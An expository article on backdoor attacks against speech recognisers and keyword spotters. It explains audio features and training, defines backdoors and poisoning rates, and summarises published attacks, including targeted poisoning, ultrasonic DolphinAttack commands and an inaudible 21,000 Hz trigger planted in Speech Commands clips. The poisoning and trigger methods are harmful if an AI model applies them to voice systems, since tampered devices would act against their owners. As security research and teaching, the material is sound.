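# Backdoor attacks on neural networks that recognise speech

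## How neural networks recognise spoken words

In a backdoor attack on a speech network, an attacker interferes with the network's training so that it gives an output the attacker chose whenever a certain sound, voice or room is present, and works normally the rest of the time. The target may be a keyword spotter or a speech recogniser. A keyword spotter decides which word from a short fixed list, if any, a person spoke in a brief clip; phones and smart speakers use one to detect a phrase such as "Hey Siri". A speech recogniser turns whole spoken sentences into text. Both are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples. Nobody writes down the rule that separates "left" from "right", and it is very hard to work out from the finished weights, so a rule added by an attacker can stay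 hidden there too.

Research on these systems often uses two public resources. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) presented a dataset of the same name, which contains 105,829 recordings of 35 English words by 2,618 speakers. Each recording lasts a second or less, and volunteers made most of them on their own phones and laptops. The other resource is OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts.

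### From microphone to spectrogram

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a changing voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Recordings in the Speech Commands dataset contain 16,000 of these measurements, called samples, per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A one-second recording of somebody saying "yes" is therefore a list of 16,000 numbers, called a waveform.

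A recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, because the converter needs more than two samples per cycle to register a vibration. At 16,000 samples a second, the limit is 8,000 Hz. At that rate, a 9,000 Hz tone can yield exactly the same samples as a 7,000 Hz tone, so recording equipment normally filters out everything over the limit to prevent such confusion. At 44,100 samples a second, the rate of a compact disc, the limit is 22,050 Hz, a little above the 20,000 Hz or so where human hearing ends. Converting a recording to a lower sampling rate lowers the limit. Radford and colleagues resample all of Whisper's audio to 16,000 samples a second, so a tone above 8,000 Hz never reaches the network.

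Individual samples of a waveform are of little use for recognising a word, because nearly all of them change if the speaker says the same word a few thousandths of a second later. Vowels and consonants differ in how their energy spreads across low and high frequencies, so most systems convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.

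*Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting Using Deep Neural Network and Connectionist Temporal Classifier* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2017) describes a keyword spotter for phones with typical settings. Software cuts the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. One second holds 98 complete windows, known as frames. A Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency in a frame. The software then adds up the energy within each of 40 frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each sum, which brings loud and quiet sounds into a comparable range. The result is 98 × 40 = 3,920 numbers per second of audio, about a quarter of the original 16,000 samples.

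The 40 bands are narrower at low frequencies than at high ones. Most systems space them along the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception. People easily tell 200 Hz from 300 Hz but hardly notice the same step at 7,000 Hz. A common formula converts a frequency of *f* hertz to 2595 × log₁₀(1 + *f*/700) mels. By this formula, half of the mel scale between 0 and 8,000 Hz lies below about 1,770 Hz. Twenty of the 40 bands therefore describe roughly the bottom fifth of the frequency range in fine detail, and the other twenty cover the rest more coarsely. The conversion discards information, so a network that receives only the grid is unaffected by changes to the waveform that leave the energy in every band the same.

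A discrete cosine transform converts the mel spectrogram into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. It describes the 40 values of each frame as a sum of smooth curves, from broad to fine. The first coefficients capture the general outline of the frame's spectrum, which depends largely on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, and developers often discard the rest. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) traces the popularity of MFCCs to older statistical models, which worked best on numbers with little correlation between them. Neural networks can use the correlations, and do as well or better with the plain mel spectrogram. The keyword spotters in the review use from 20 to 128 mel bands, and the number has little effect on accuracy unless the resolution becomes very poor.

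Some networks take the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram, and their first layers learn suitable filters. *Direct Modeling of Raw Audio with DNNs for Wake Word Detection*, an Amazon paper, found that, with enough training data, a raw-audio network missed fewer wake words than one that took band energies as input, an improvement of about 12% on the paper's summary measure. Among speech recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and the related HuBERT and data2vec also take the raw waveform. Both kinds of input are still in use, and *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* (2026) uses compact keyword spotters of each kind as baselines.

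### Network types

A spectrogram is similar enough to a picture that methods for images work on it. *Speech Recognition* (2018) shrank each spectrogram to a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and treated keyword spotting as image recognition.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a keyword spotter, the last layer has one unit for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns the totals *x* of these units into probabilities that add up to one: p_j = exp(x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_k). López-Espejo and colleagues illustrate this with a spotter whose four possible answers are "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. Given a clip of the word "left", it assigns that answer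 a probability of 0.8.

Designs differ mainly in how the layers between input and output connect the frames. A convolutional network slides small filters, each perhaps three frames by three bands, across the whole grid. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as a rising streak of energy. It uses the same weights at every position, so it responds to the pattern anywhere in the clip, and this sharing also keeps the number of weights low. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

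Recurrent networks process the frames in order and carry a set of numbers forward from each frame to the next, as a running summary of the sound so far. This suits audio that arrives continuously. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, by Arık, Kliegl and colleagues, combines convolutional layers, which find local patterns, with recurrent layers, which follow those patterns through time.

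A transformer processes all the frames together. Its central operation, attention, computes how relevant every other frame is to each frame and mixes in their information accordingly, so the beginning of a sentence can directly influence how the end is recognised. This takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of frames. A popular hybrid, the Conformer, adds convolutional layers to a transformer.

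Designs that need less computation are still the most common on small devices. Garai and Samui (2025), in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, reviewed almost 250 papers and found that convolutional networks had a 43.9% share and transformers 12.2%. Most of the remainder were plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

### Training

Before training, the network's weights are small random numbers, so its answers are no better than guesses. The training program runs a batch of labelled clips through the network and compares the resulting probabilities with the labels. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which for a single clip is C = −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. With natural logarithms, the error for a clip labelled "left" is 0.22 if the network gives "left" a probability of 0.8, and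 2.30 if it gives "left" a probability of 0.1.

Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε × ∂C/∂w, where C is the error and ε sets the size of the step. It then repeats the process with the next batch. In *CircleMatch*, Sun and Gao (2026) trained a family of very small keyword spotters this way, making 100 passes through the training clips in batches of 256.

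The training procedure does not use information about what people meant by a label. If a feature of the sound reliably occurs with the label "left", giving weight to that feature lowers the error, whether it is the vowel or the hum of a particular microphone. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) warned in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that networks with many layers can pick up accidental regularities in their training examples.

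Developers test networks on recordings kept out of training, because a network that had merely memorised its training clips would fail on them. Warden supplied lists that assign every Speech Commands clip to one purpose, and *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) reports 84,843 clips for training, 9,981 for adjustments during development and 11,005 for the final test. This safeguard is limited because the test clips come from the same collection as the training clips and share its peculiarities. The test also does not show how the network responds to sounds that occur in no test clip.

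### Keyword spotters and speech recognisers

A keyword spotter has to be small because it listens all the time. Warden points out that sending every sound in a home to a remote server would be costly and bad for privacy, so the spotter runs on the device and opens the connection only after it detects its keyword. Garai and Samui report that such devices typically have under 2 megabytes of permanent storage. The phone spotter built by Wang and colleagues used between 0.5 and 1.5 megabytes of memory. Many spotters have well under a million weights, and Sun and Gao's smallest has 982.

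In the standard Speech Commands test, a spotter chooses among twelve answers: ten words ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), "unknown word" and "silence". In real use, the audio is not already cut into one-second clips, so the spotter processes it in successive windows. López-Espejo and colleagues note that if the windows overlap, the spotter may report one spoken word twice, and if they do not, a word may be split between two windows and score too low in both. Products therefore add a small program that tracks the probabilities over time before acting on them. Some newer spotters also work without a fixed list of words. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (Segal-Feldman, Bradlow and colleagues, 2025) presents one that accepts any word typed in as text and needs 4.2 million weights in its smallest version.

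Speech recognition is difficult because neither the number of words nor their position in the recording is known in advance. One solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Wang and colleagues also used for their phone spotter. For every frame, the network assigns a probability to each speech sound and to a blank. Choosing one symbol per frame produces a path. Merging consecutive repeats and then deleting blanks turns the path into a sequence of sounds, so "aa-b-c" and "-abbcc" both become "abc". Training raises the combined probability of all paths that yield the correct sequence, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins in the recording.

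Whisper instead uses a transformer with two parts. The first is an encoder, which turns audio into internal numbers for later parts of the network to use. It receives 30 seconds of sound as a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and about 3,000 frames, or 240,000 numbers. Two convolutional layers halve the number of time steps, leaving one for every 20 milliseconds, and transformer layers then process the result. The second part, the decoder, writes the transcript one word or fragment at a time, using the encoder's output and the text so far. Special markers at the start specify the language and whether to transcribe or to translate into English. Radford and colleagues released five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights. Several more recent recognisers use a complete language model as the decoder. One of these, Mistral's Voxtral Small, has 24 billion weights.

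Whisper owes much of its accuracy to the quantity of its training data. A medium-sized version that Radford and colleagues trained on 3,405 hours of audio got 30.5% of English words wrong on average, compared with 9.9% when trained on the full 680,000 hours. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, concludes that scale and variety can substitute for careful curation. That is a fair judgement about accuracy, but no team can check so much audio by ear. Whisper's developers used automatic filters, which for example removed transcripts written entirely in capitals because they were probably machine-generated, and inspected the sources that gave the most errors.

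The dataset still contained many errors. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations were actually English speech with English captions. Early versions of Whisper also tended to insert speakers' names, nearly always wrong ones, because many transcripts on the internet name the person talking. The developers corrected this by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case transcripts without such names. The network had learned an unwanted rule by accident from a regularity in its data, and the developers noticed because the rule affected its output in ordinary use.

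### Accuracy from hidden Markov models to 2026

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate, which is the number of replaced, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the heating off" and the transcript reads "turn heating on", one word is missing and one is replaced, so the rate is two errors in four words, or 50%.

Until about 2010, most recognisers used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of short states, each a portion of a speech sound, and assigns a probability to every step from one state to the next. The states are called hidden because the recording contains only their acoustic effects. A Gaussian mixture model scores how well each frame fits each state, and a search then finds the most probable sequence.

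At first, neural networks took over only the scoring. Hinton and colleagues, who compiled results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reported that this cut the word error rate on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations, from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training data. The older design needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. Some gains were much smaller, such as on broadcast news, where the rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5%. Later designs dropped the hidden Markov model. López-Espejo and colleagues date the first keyword spotter of this kind to 2014.

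Keyword spotting on clean, pre-cut clips is now close to solved. Warden's example network got 88.2% of the twelve-answer test right in 2018, and *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) reports that the best systems score over 98% on Speech Commands. Small networks have improved even more. Sun and Gao's networks reach 86.9% with 982 weights, which is within about a point of the 2018 example, 95.0% with 3,238 and 96.2% with 6,694. Accuracy on clips somewhat overstates how well these systems work in daily use. When Warden ran the 2018 network on a continuous ten-minute recording, it correctly identified only 46% of the words, though it raised no false alarms.

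The most useful public comparison of speech recognisers is *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), where ASR stands for automatic speech recognition. On 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems. On short English recordings, Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate, 5.42%, and Whisper Large v3, a later version of the original Whisper, had 7.44%. Recordings longer than 30 seconds are harder to transcribe. The best system had an error rate of 7.32% on them, and Whisper Large v3 had 11.2%. Whisper remains influential despite its rank, since about a third of the open models on the list derive from its encoder or design. Progress has continued since March. In September 2026, *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported an error rate of 1.7% for a new Chinese model, but the testing firm Artificial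 Analysis measured this on a different set of recordings, so it does not mean a threefold gain over Cohere's system.

How close speech recognition networks come to human performance depends on the material. On 25 varied recordings, Radford and colleagues found that professional transcribers working without computer help did better than the original Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. Another of their comparisons shows that a single test can be misleading. Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, both had a word error rate of 2.7% on that collection, but over thirteen other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%.

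Accuracy also depends on the speaker. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model for children's speech that makes roughly half as many errors as leading open alternatives. Even this model has a word error rate of 31% for three- and four-year-olds, compared with 5% from the age of twelve. The Open ASR Leaderboard has begun to test for such differences among adults, and *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents in November 2026.

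Word error rate also counts every word equally, even though software that acts on a transcript may depend on a single word being right. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 values that have to be exactly right, such as phone numbers, file paths and command options. Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper transcribed 87.31% of the values correctly and Parakeet 78.81%.

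## What a backdoor is and how it differs from other attacks on speech systems

The trigger of a backdoor is the audio feature that activates it, such as a faint tone, and the target output is the output the attacker wants.

### Formal definition

Let *f* be the network, *x* a clean clip and *y* its correct label. Let *T* be a function that takes any clip and returns the same clip with the trigger in it, and let *t* be the target output. The network has a backdoor if both of these equations hold for nearly every clip:

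*f*(*x*) = *y*  and  *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*

The word "nearly" is needed because even untampered networks make mistakes. If *t* is "left", a backdoored keyword spotter outputs "stop" for a clean recording of "stop", but outputs "left" when the trigger is present with the same word.

For many triggers, *T* adds a fixed sound *v* to the clip sample by sample, so *T*(*x*) = *x* + *v*. Other triggers change the whole clip, for example by raising its pitch or by mixing in delayed, weakened copies of it to imitate the echoes of a particular room. A particular person's voice can also be the trigger, in which case the recording contains no separate sound that a defender could find and cut out.

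The target output of an attack is one of the system's labels in a keyword spotter, a piece of text in a speech recogniser, and a person in a system that identifies speakers. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (Yan, Lan and Yan, 2023) surveys attacks on both speech and speaker recognition.

The idea of a backdoor comes from research on images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) dates the first backdoor attacks on neural networks to 2017. In one of them, researchers put a small sunflower on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs, so that the network would learn to classify any stop sign with a sunflower as a speed-limit sign.

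### Poisoned training data

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means changing the training data. The poisoned training set consists of clean examples, D_c, and examples that the attacker has altered, D_p. The poisoning rate α is the altered share:

α = |D_p| / (|D_c| + |D_p|)

The bars show the number of examples in each group. The training program handles both groups the same way, so the network learns a trigger that always occurs with the label "left" just as it learns any other feature of the sound.

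A poisoning rate that is low overall can be much higher within the target class. For example, a training set might have 10,000 clips, with 1,000 for each of ten words. If an attacker adds the trigger to 100 clips of words other than "left" and relabels them "left", the overall poisoning rate is 1%, but 9.1% of the 1,100 clips now labelled "left" are poisoned.

The poisoning rate an attack needs varies widely. Guo and colleagues report that one of the 2017 attacks, on a network that reads handwritten digits, used a poisoning rate of 10%. More than 99% of triggered images then gave the target output, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.17%. Another attack from that year used black-framed glasses as the trigger for a face recognition network, and succeeded more than 90% of the time with a poisoning rate of about 0.01%.

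### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of clips without the trigger that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of clips with the trigger for which the network gives the target output.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 clips, 100 for each of ten words, and the target output is "left". The tester first runs all the clips through the network unaltered. If the network labels 950 correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%, and the tester compares this with a network of the same design trained on clean data. If that network scores 95.5%, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, which few developers would notice.

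To measure the attack success rate, the tester sets aside the 100 clips of "left" and adds the trigger to the other 900. If the network labels 873 of those as "left", the rate is 873/900 = 97%. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class from the measure because the network should label clips of "left" as "left" anyway. An untampered network that ignores the trigger might label 95 of the 100 clips of "left" correctly and mistake 5 of the other 900 for "left". Its attack success rate would appear to be 10% if the test included all 1,000 clips, but it is 5/900, or 0.6%, without the target class.

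Including clips of the target word inflates the success rate most when the attack is weak. A backdoor that works on 90 of the 900 clips has a success rate of 10%, but adding 100 clips of "left", 95 of them correctly recognised, would raise it to 18.5%. With 35 equally common words, the increase would be at most about 3 percentage points, because the target word would make up a smaller share of the clips.

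A careful tester also runs the triggered clips through an untampered network. A loud trigger may drown out the speech, and a network that can no longer recognise the word may tend to output "left" anyway. If the untampered network outputs "left" for 200 of the 900 clips, 22% of the apparent success is not due to poisoning.

### What the attacker controls

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists six attacker capabilities in its classification of attacks on machine learning. Four are control of the training data, the model, the data the model receives in use, and the source code. The other two are access to the model's answers and a restriction, that the attacker cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples. For backdoors, the main question is whether the attacker can reach some of the training data, the whole training run or the finished weights.

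An attacker with access to some of the training data contributes altered recordings, and the developer then trains the model on them. Volunteers recorded most of Speech Commands, and Whisper's training audio came from the internet, so outsiders can contribute to both kinds of collection. NIST notes that even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Attackers may also be able to contribute altered data after release if the developer keeps training the model on new material. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter.

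An attacker can gain control of the whole training run when a company outsources training to another firm or a cloud service. The attacker can then choose every label and change the training procedure, for example by replacing the usual measure of error with one that makes the backdoor easier to learn. The attacker can also adjust the trigger and the weights jointly until they work well together. The customer receives only the finished network, so cannot inspect the training data.

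An attacker who obtains a network's trained weights can alter the network and pass it on. In one attack described by NIST, the attacker takes a trained network, works out a sound or pattern to which it already responds strongly, and retrains it on other data containing that pattern. In another attack, TrojanNet, the attacker inserts a separate malicious module into the network. In both cases, the original training data may be clean.

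Researchers often use the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" for backdoor attacks, but with different meanings. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack grey-box if the attacker can only poison data, and white-box if the attacker also controls the model's training or design. NIST uses them to describe how much the attacker knows.

### False labels and true labels

In a false-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to clips of "stop", "yes" and other words and labels them all "left". Only the trigger predicts this label, since the spoken words conflict with it, so the network readily learns to link the trigger to "left". But anyone who listens to such a clip can notice that the label is wrong.

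In a clean-label attack, the altered clips labelled "left" do contain that word. This suits an attacker who can submit recordings but cannot control how the developer labels them. It is also much harder to carry out, because the network can learn the right answer from the word itself and is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger.

Guo and colleagues collected results from image recognition that show how attackers have dealt with this. A 2018 attack changed a single pixel in every training picture of the target class. The network relied on that pixel so heavily that it no longer recognised the class without it, which defeats the purpose of a backdoor. A 2019 attack avoided the problem by altering only 20% to 30% of the class, with a fairly strong pattern. By 2021, researchers needed to alter only 0.5% of the class for a success rate above 90%. Some attacks also weaken the features that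 normally identify the class, so that the network has to use the trigger. NIST concluded in 2025 that true-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic.

### Related attacks and faults

Several other problems make a voice-controlled device do something its owner did not want. They differ in whether anyone has tampered with the network and in what input the device receives at the time of the unwanted action.

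| Attack or fault | Tampering with the network | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Any speech, with the trigger | Target output |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | One particular recording, unaltered | Wrong output for that recording |
| Adversarial example | No | Speech with a specially computed disturbance | Wrong output |
| Inaudible command | No | A real command, shifted to ultrasound | Correct recognition of a command that people cannot hear |
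| Accidental wake-up | No | Ordinary speech or noise | The device takes it for its wake word |

The literature does not always distinguish backdoors from other attacks. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) uses "backdoor" for inaudible signals that attackers embed in music clips or voicemail messages. By the definition above, such a signal involves a backdoor only if someone has tampered with the network that receives it.

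### Targeted poisoning

Targeted poisoning makes a network misrecognise one recording the attacker picked in advance. *VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) presented the first attack of this kind on speech recognition. In its main example, somebody says "three eight two", and a recogniser trained on the poisoned data transcribes it as "three nine two". The attacker does not alter the recording or aim to change how the recogniser handles other people's "eight".

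The attack targets recognisers in which a neural network assigns every frame to a state of a hidden Markov model, so changing a word means changing a series of states. Aghakhani and colleagues first find out how long each state of "nine" typically lasts in the training data, and use this to choose a new state for every frame of the recorded "eight". For each of these frames, they select training frames already labelled with its new state and alter them so that the network will associate the frame from "eight" with them.

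This last step relies on a geometric fact. The final layer of the network is linear, so if it assigns a group of points to one class, it also assigns every point enclosed by the group to that class. Let Φ(*x*) be the numbers that the final layer receives for frame *x*. Aghakhani and colleagues adjust the *P* poisoned frames *x*_p to bring their average close to the target frame *x*_τ, by minimising

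‖Φ(*x*_τ) − (1/*P*) Σ_p Φ(*x*_p)‖²

They do not know the victim's weights, so they average this distance over eight networks of their own, which they retrain from scratch every round.

They tested the attack on TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits. It succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts (86.67%) after altering an average of 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set. Accuracy on ordinary recordings was 97.8%, compared with 98.8% without the attack. The success rate was the same when the victim used a different network and recordings of different speakers. When they simulated playing the target recording through the air in three rooms, the rate fell to between 33% and 73%. On Speech Commands, the paper reports a success rate of 80% over 15 attempts, but its list of individual attempts shows 11 successes, or 73%.

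These percentages cannot be compared with a backdoor's attack success rate, which is measured on many triggered clips in one network. Each of the 30 attempts used a newly poisoned network and a single recording.

Aghakhani and colleagues also checked whether their poisoned clips were correctly labelled, which they point out studies of images had failed to do. They asked 23 people to transcribe a sample, and the transcripts matched the labels for 87% of the clips. A developer who listened to the remaining 13% could have become suspicious.

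Guo and colleagues treat a similar attack on images as a backdoor whose trigger is the target image itself. That stretches the term, because no function *T* can transfer the effect to another input. NIST lists targeted and backdoor poisoning separately. An attacker can combine a backdoor trigger with anything a person says, but targeted poisoning only has an effect if the attacker gets one particular recording played.

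### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make an untampered network give a wrong answer. The attacker usually makes one by following the training procedure but adjusting the clip instead of the network's weights. In the simplest form, each step changes the clip *x* by Δ*x* = −ε × ∂C/∂*x*, where ε is the step size and C is the error measured against the label that the attacker wants. Many small steps can produce a clip that sounds like "stop" to a person but that the network labels "left".

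*Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) dates the discovery of such inputs to 2013 and reviews their use against speech systems. Some attacks work only if the attacker feeds the altered file directly into the software, while others still work when the file is played through a loudspeaker. Most disturbances work on only one recording, but researchers have also found universal ones that disrupt recognition of many recordings.

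A universal disturbance closely resembles a backdoor trigger because in both cases one sound affects many inputs. However, an attacker who plants a backdoor can pick almost any sound and teach the network to respond to it, whereas an attacker without access to training has to search for one that the network already responds to wrongly. Retraining from scratch on clean data would therefore remove a backdoor, but the new network would still be open to adversarial examples, which NIST describes as widespread across network designs. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that combines the two methods. It computes a universal disturbance for images and uses it as the trigger in poisoned training data, so that the network's existing weakness helps it to learn the backdoor.

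### Inaudible commands

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) exploits the microphone, using voice commands played at frequencies above 20,000 Hz, which people cannot hear. Recording equipment normally filters out such frequencies before they reach the network, but the microphone slightly distorts the sound before it reaches the filter. If *s* is the incoming signal, the microphone's output is roughly A*s* + B*s*², where A and B are constants.

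The attacker uses the voice command *m*(*t*) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency *f*_c:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*f*_c*t*)

Squaring this signal gives ½ + *m*(*t*) + ½*m*(*t*)², plus components at around twice the tone's frequency. The filter removes the ultrasound and leaves the original command *m*(*t*), with some distortion from the squared term.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device, including phones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car, and every one accepted at least some inaudible commands. The attack's maximum range varied from 2 centimetres for an iPhone 6 Plus to 175 centimetres for an iPhone 4s. The commands included "turn on airplane mode" and, for the Echo, "open the back door". Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner's voice, but 35 of 89 synthetic voices activated a phone that the researchers had trained on a different synthetic voice.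 These results are for devices from 2017, but Liu and colleagues still counted ultrasonic attacks among the four main kinds of attack in 2023.

In an attack that uses inaudible voice commands, the speech recogniser correctly transcribes a real command. The fault is that the device then acts on a voice that nobody in the room can hear. An inaudible tone can also trigger a backdoor, but that tone contains no words, and an untampered network would not be expected to treat it as a command.

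### Accidental wake-ups

Smart speakers sometimes activate when nobody has said their wake word. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers with television shows, news and other audio, and published more than 1,000 sounds that wrongly activated them. A well-known earlier example is "cocaine noodles", which Google's assistant mistook for "OK Google".

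Such errors follow from how the devices detect the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues examined the software of an Amazon Echo and found that its keyword spotter gives each sound a score between 0 and 1. The device normally wakes up at scores above 0.57, and lowers the threshold to 0.43 while it plays music. A higher threshold would prevent some false alarms but make the device miss more real requests. Amazon and other large manufacturers therefore use a more powerful recogniser on their servers to check the wake word again.

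Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television shows to seven smart speakers and repeated the experiment in the United States and Britain. They observed up to 0.95 false activations per hour. Many did not recur when they replayed the same passage, whereas an attacker would want a backdoor to work every time. They also looked for undocumented wake words, which could have pointed to a hidden rule, but found no evidence of any.

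Some incidents that look like accidental wake-ups involve no recognition error. In 2017, a Burger King commercial included the words "OK, Google" and a question about the Whopper, and Google devices in viewers' homes correctly recognised the words and answered the question. Liu and colleagues list this incident among the risks of voice control.

### Hard cases

The definition of a backdoor requires only that the trigger leads to the target output, no matter who produces it. For example, an attacker could train a keyword spotter to answer "off" whenever a doorbell rings in the background. A visitor who later rings the bell would then switch off the heating, even if the attacker is absent and unaware of it. *STEP* mentions research on such passive backdoors, which everyday background sounds set off. NIST states that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the data that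 the model receives in use. This is true of the usual attack, in which somebody deliberately adds the trigger, but it does not quite fit passive backdoors.

A backdoor is easier to discover if its trigger is an everyday sound. Suppose a doorbell makes the network output "off". If 20 of 1,000 ordinary test clips contain a doorbell and 18 of those contain a word other than "off", the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by up to 1.8 percentage points. A developer who listened to the errors might notice that they all contained a doorbell. If only one clip contains a doorbell, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points, which would pass for chance. "Clean" clips therefore have to be clips without the trigger, even if no attacker has tampered with the test recordings.

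The opposite case is an untampered network that answers "off" whenever a certain dishwasher is running, perhaps because many of the volunteers who recorded "off" stood in their kitchens. The network satisfies both equations of the definition, with the noise of the dishwasher as *T* and "off" as *t*, but it has no backdoor because no attacker chose them. For the same reason, the speakers' names that early versions of Whisper inserted into transcripts were a fault and not a backdoor.

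Testing the network's behaviour cannot show whether an attacker planted a fault or the network learned it by accident. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. The researchers assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and looked for the examples that contain it. But an attacker may plant a weaker feature, and the sound of a dishwasher may be a very strong one. The two faults are equally bad for the owner of the heating system, and a developer would want to remove both. Proving that an attacker was responsible, however, requires evidence from outside the network, such as the original training clips and a record of who supplied them.

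## A keyword spotter poisoned with an inaudible tone

One of the first backdoor attacks on a speech network used a burst of background noise as its trigger. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, altered a network that recognised spoken digits so that, for example, it labelled a noisy "five" as "seven". *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) traces the early attacks on speech to methods developed for images. The triggers in these early speech attacks were audible, so a listener could notice something odd in a poisoned clip. Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Hear It?*, instead used a tone too high for people to hear, and tested it on three keyword spotters and a phone.

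### Noise that changed spoken digits

Liu, Ma and colleagues had the digit network's weights but none of its training recordings. They set aside part of the input for the noise and picked an internal unit with strong connections to the layer before it. They then adjusted the noise until this unit responded as strongly as possible. To replace the missing recordings, they adjusted artificial inputs until the network confidently assigned each one to a digit. Finally, they retrained the later layers on these inputs with and without the noise, giving the plain versions their correct labels and the noisy ones the target output. The whole procedure took about seven hours on a laptop.

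When the noise covered 5% of the clip, the attack succeeded 82.8% of the time, and clean accuracy, originally about 99%, fell by 7.0 percentage points. At 10% of the clip, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. At 15%, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the longest noise was both the most reliable trigger and the least damaging to normal use.

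In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) planted a similar backdoor by poisoning the training data. They added 300 noisy clips to 3,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 9.1%, and labelled each noisy clip with the next digit up, so that "three" became "four". The trained network labelled 99% of clean clips correctly but gave the next digit up for only 77% of noisy ones. The next-digit rule is probably harder to learn than a single target output, because the network still has to recognise the digit to give the next one.

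### How Koffas and colleagues poisoned the clips

Koffas and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter a few training clips but does not know the network's design. They used a 30-word version of Speech Commands, which had 58,252 clips after they discarded those shorter than a second, and a smaller set with ten of the words, which had 21,312. They converted all the clips from 16,000 to 44,100 samples a second, mixed a pure 21,000 Hz tone into a few of the training clips, and labelled those clips "off" in the ten-word set and "on" in the 30-word set.

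They kept 20% of the clips for the final test and 20% of the rest for checks during training. That left 64% for training, or about 13,640 clips in the ten-word set and about 37,280 in the 30-word set. The 80 poisoned clips therefore made up 0.59% of the training clips in the ten-word set and 0.21% in the 30-word set.

Poisoned clips made up a much larger share of the target class. If the ten words were equally common, "off" had about 1,364 training clips before the attack. Around 72 of the 80 poisoned clips came from other words, so "off" then had about 1,436 clips, 5.6% of which contained the tone. In the 30-word set, the share was about 6%. This similarity may be why Koffas and colleagues found no significant differences between the two sets, even though the overall poisoning rates differ by a factor of almost three.

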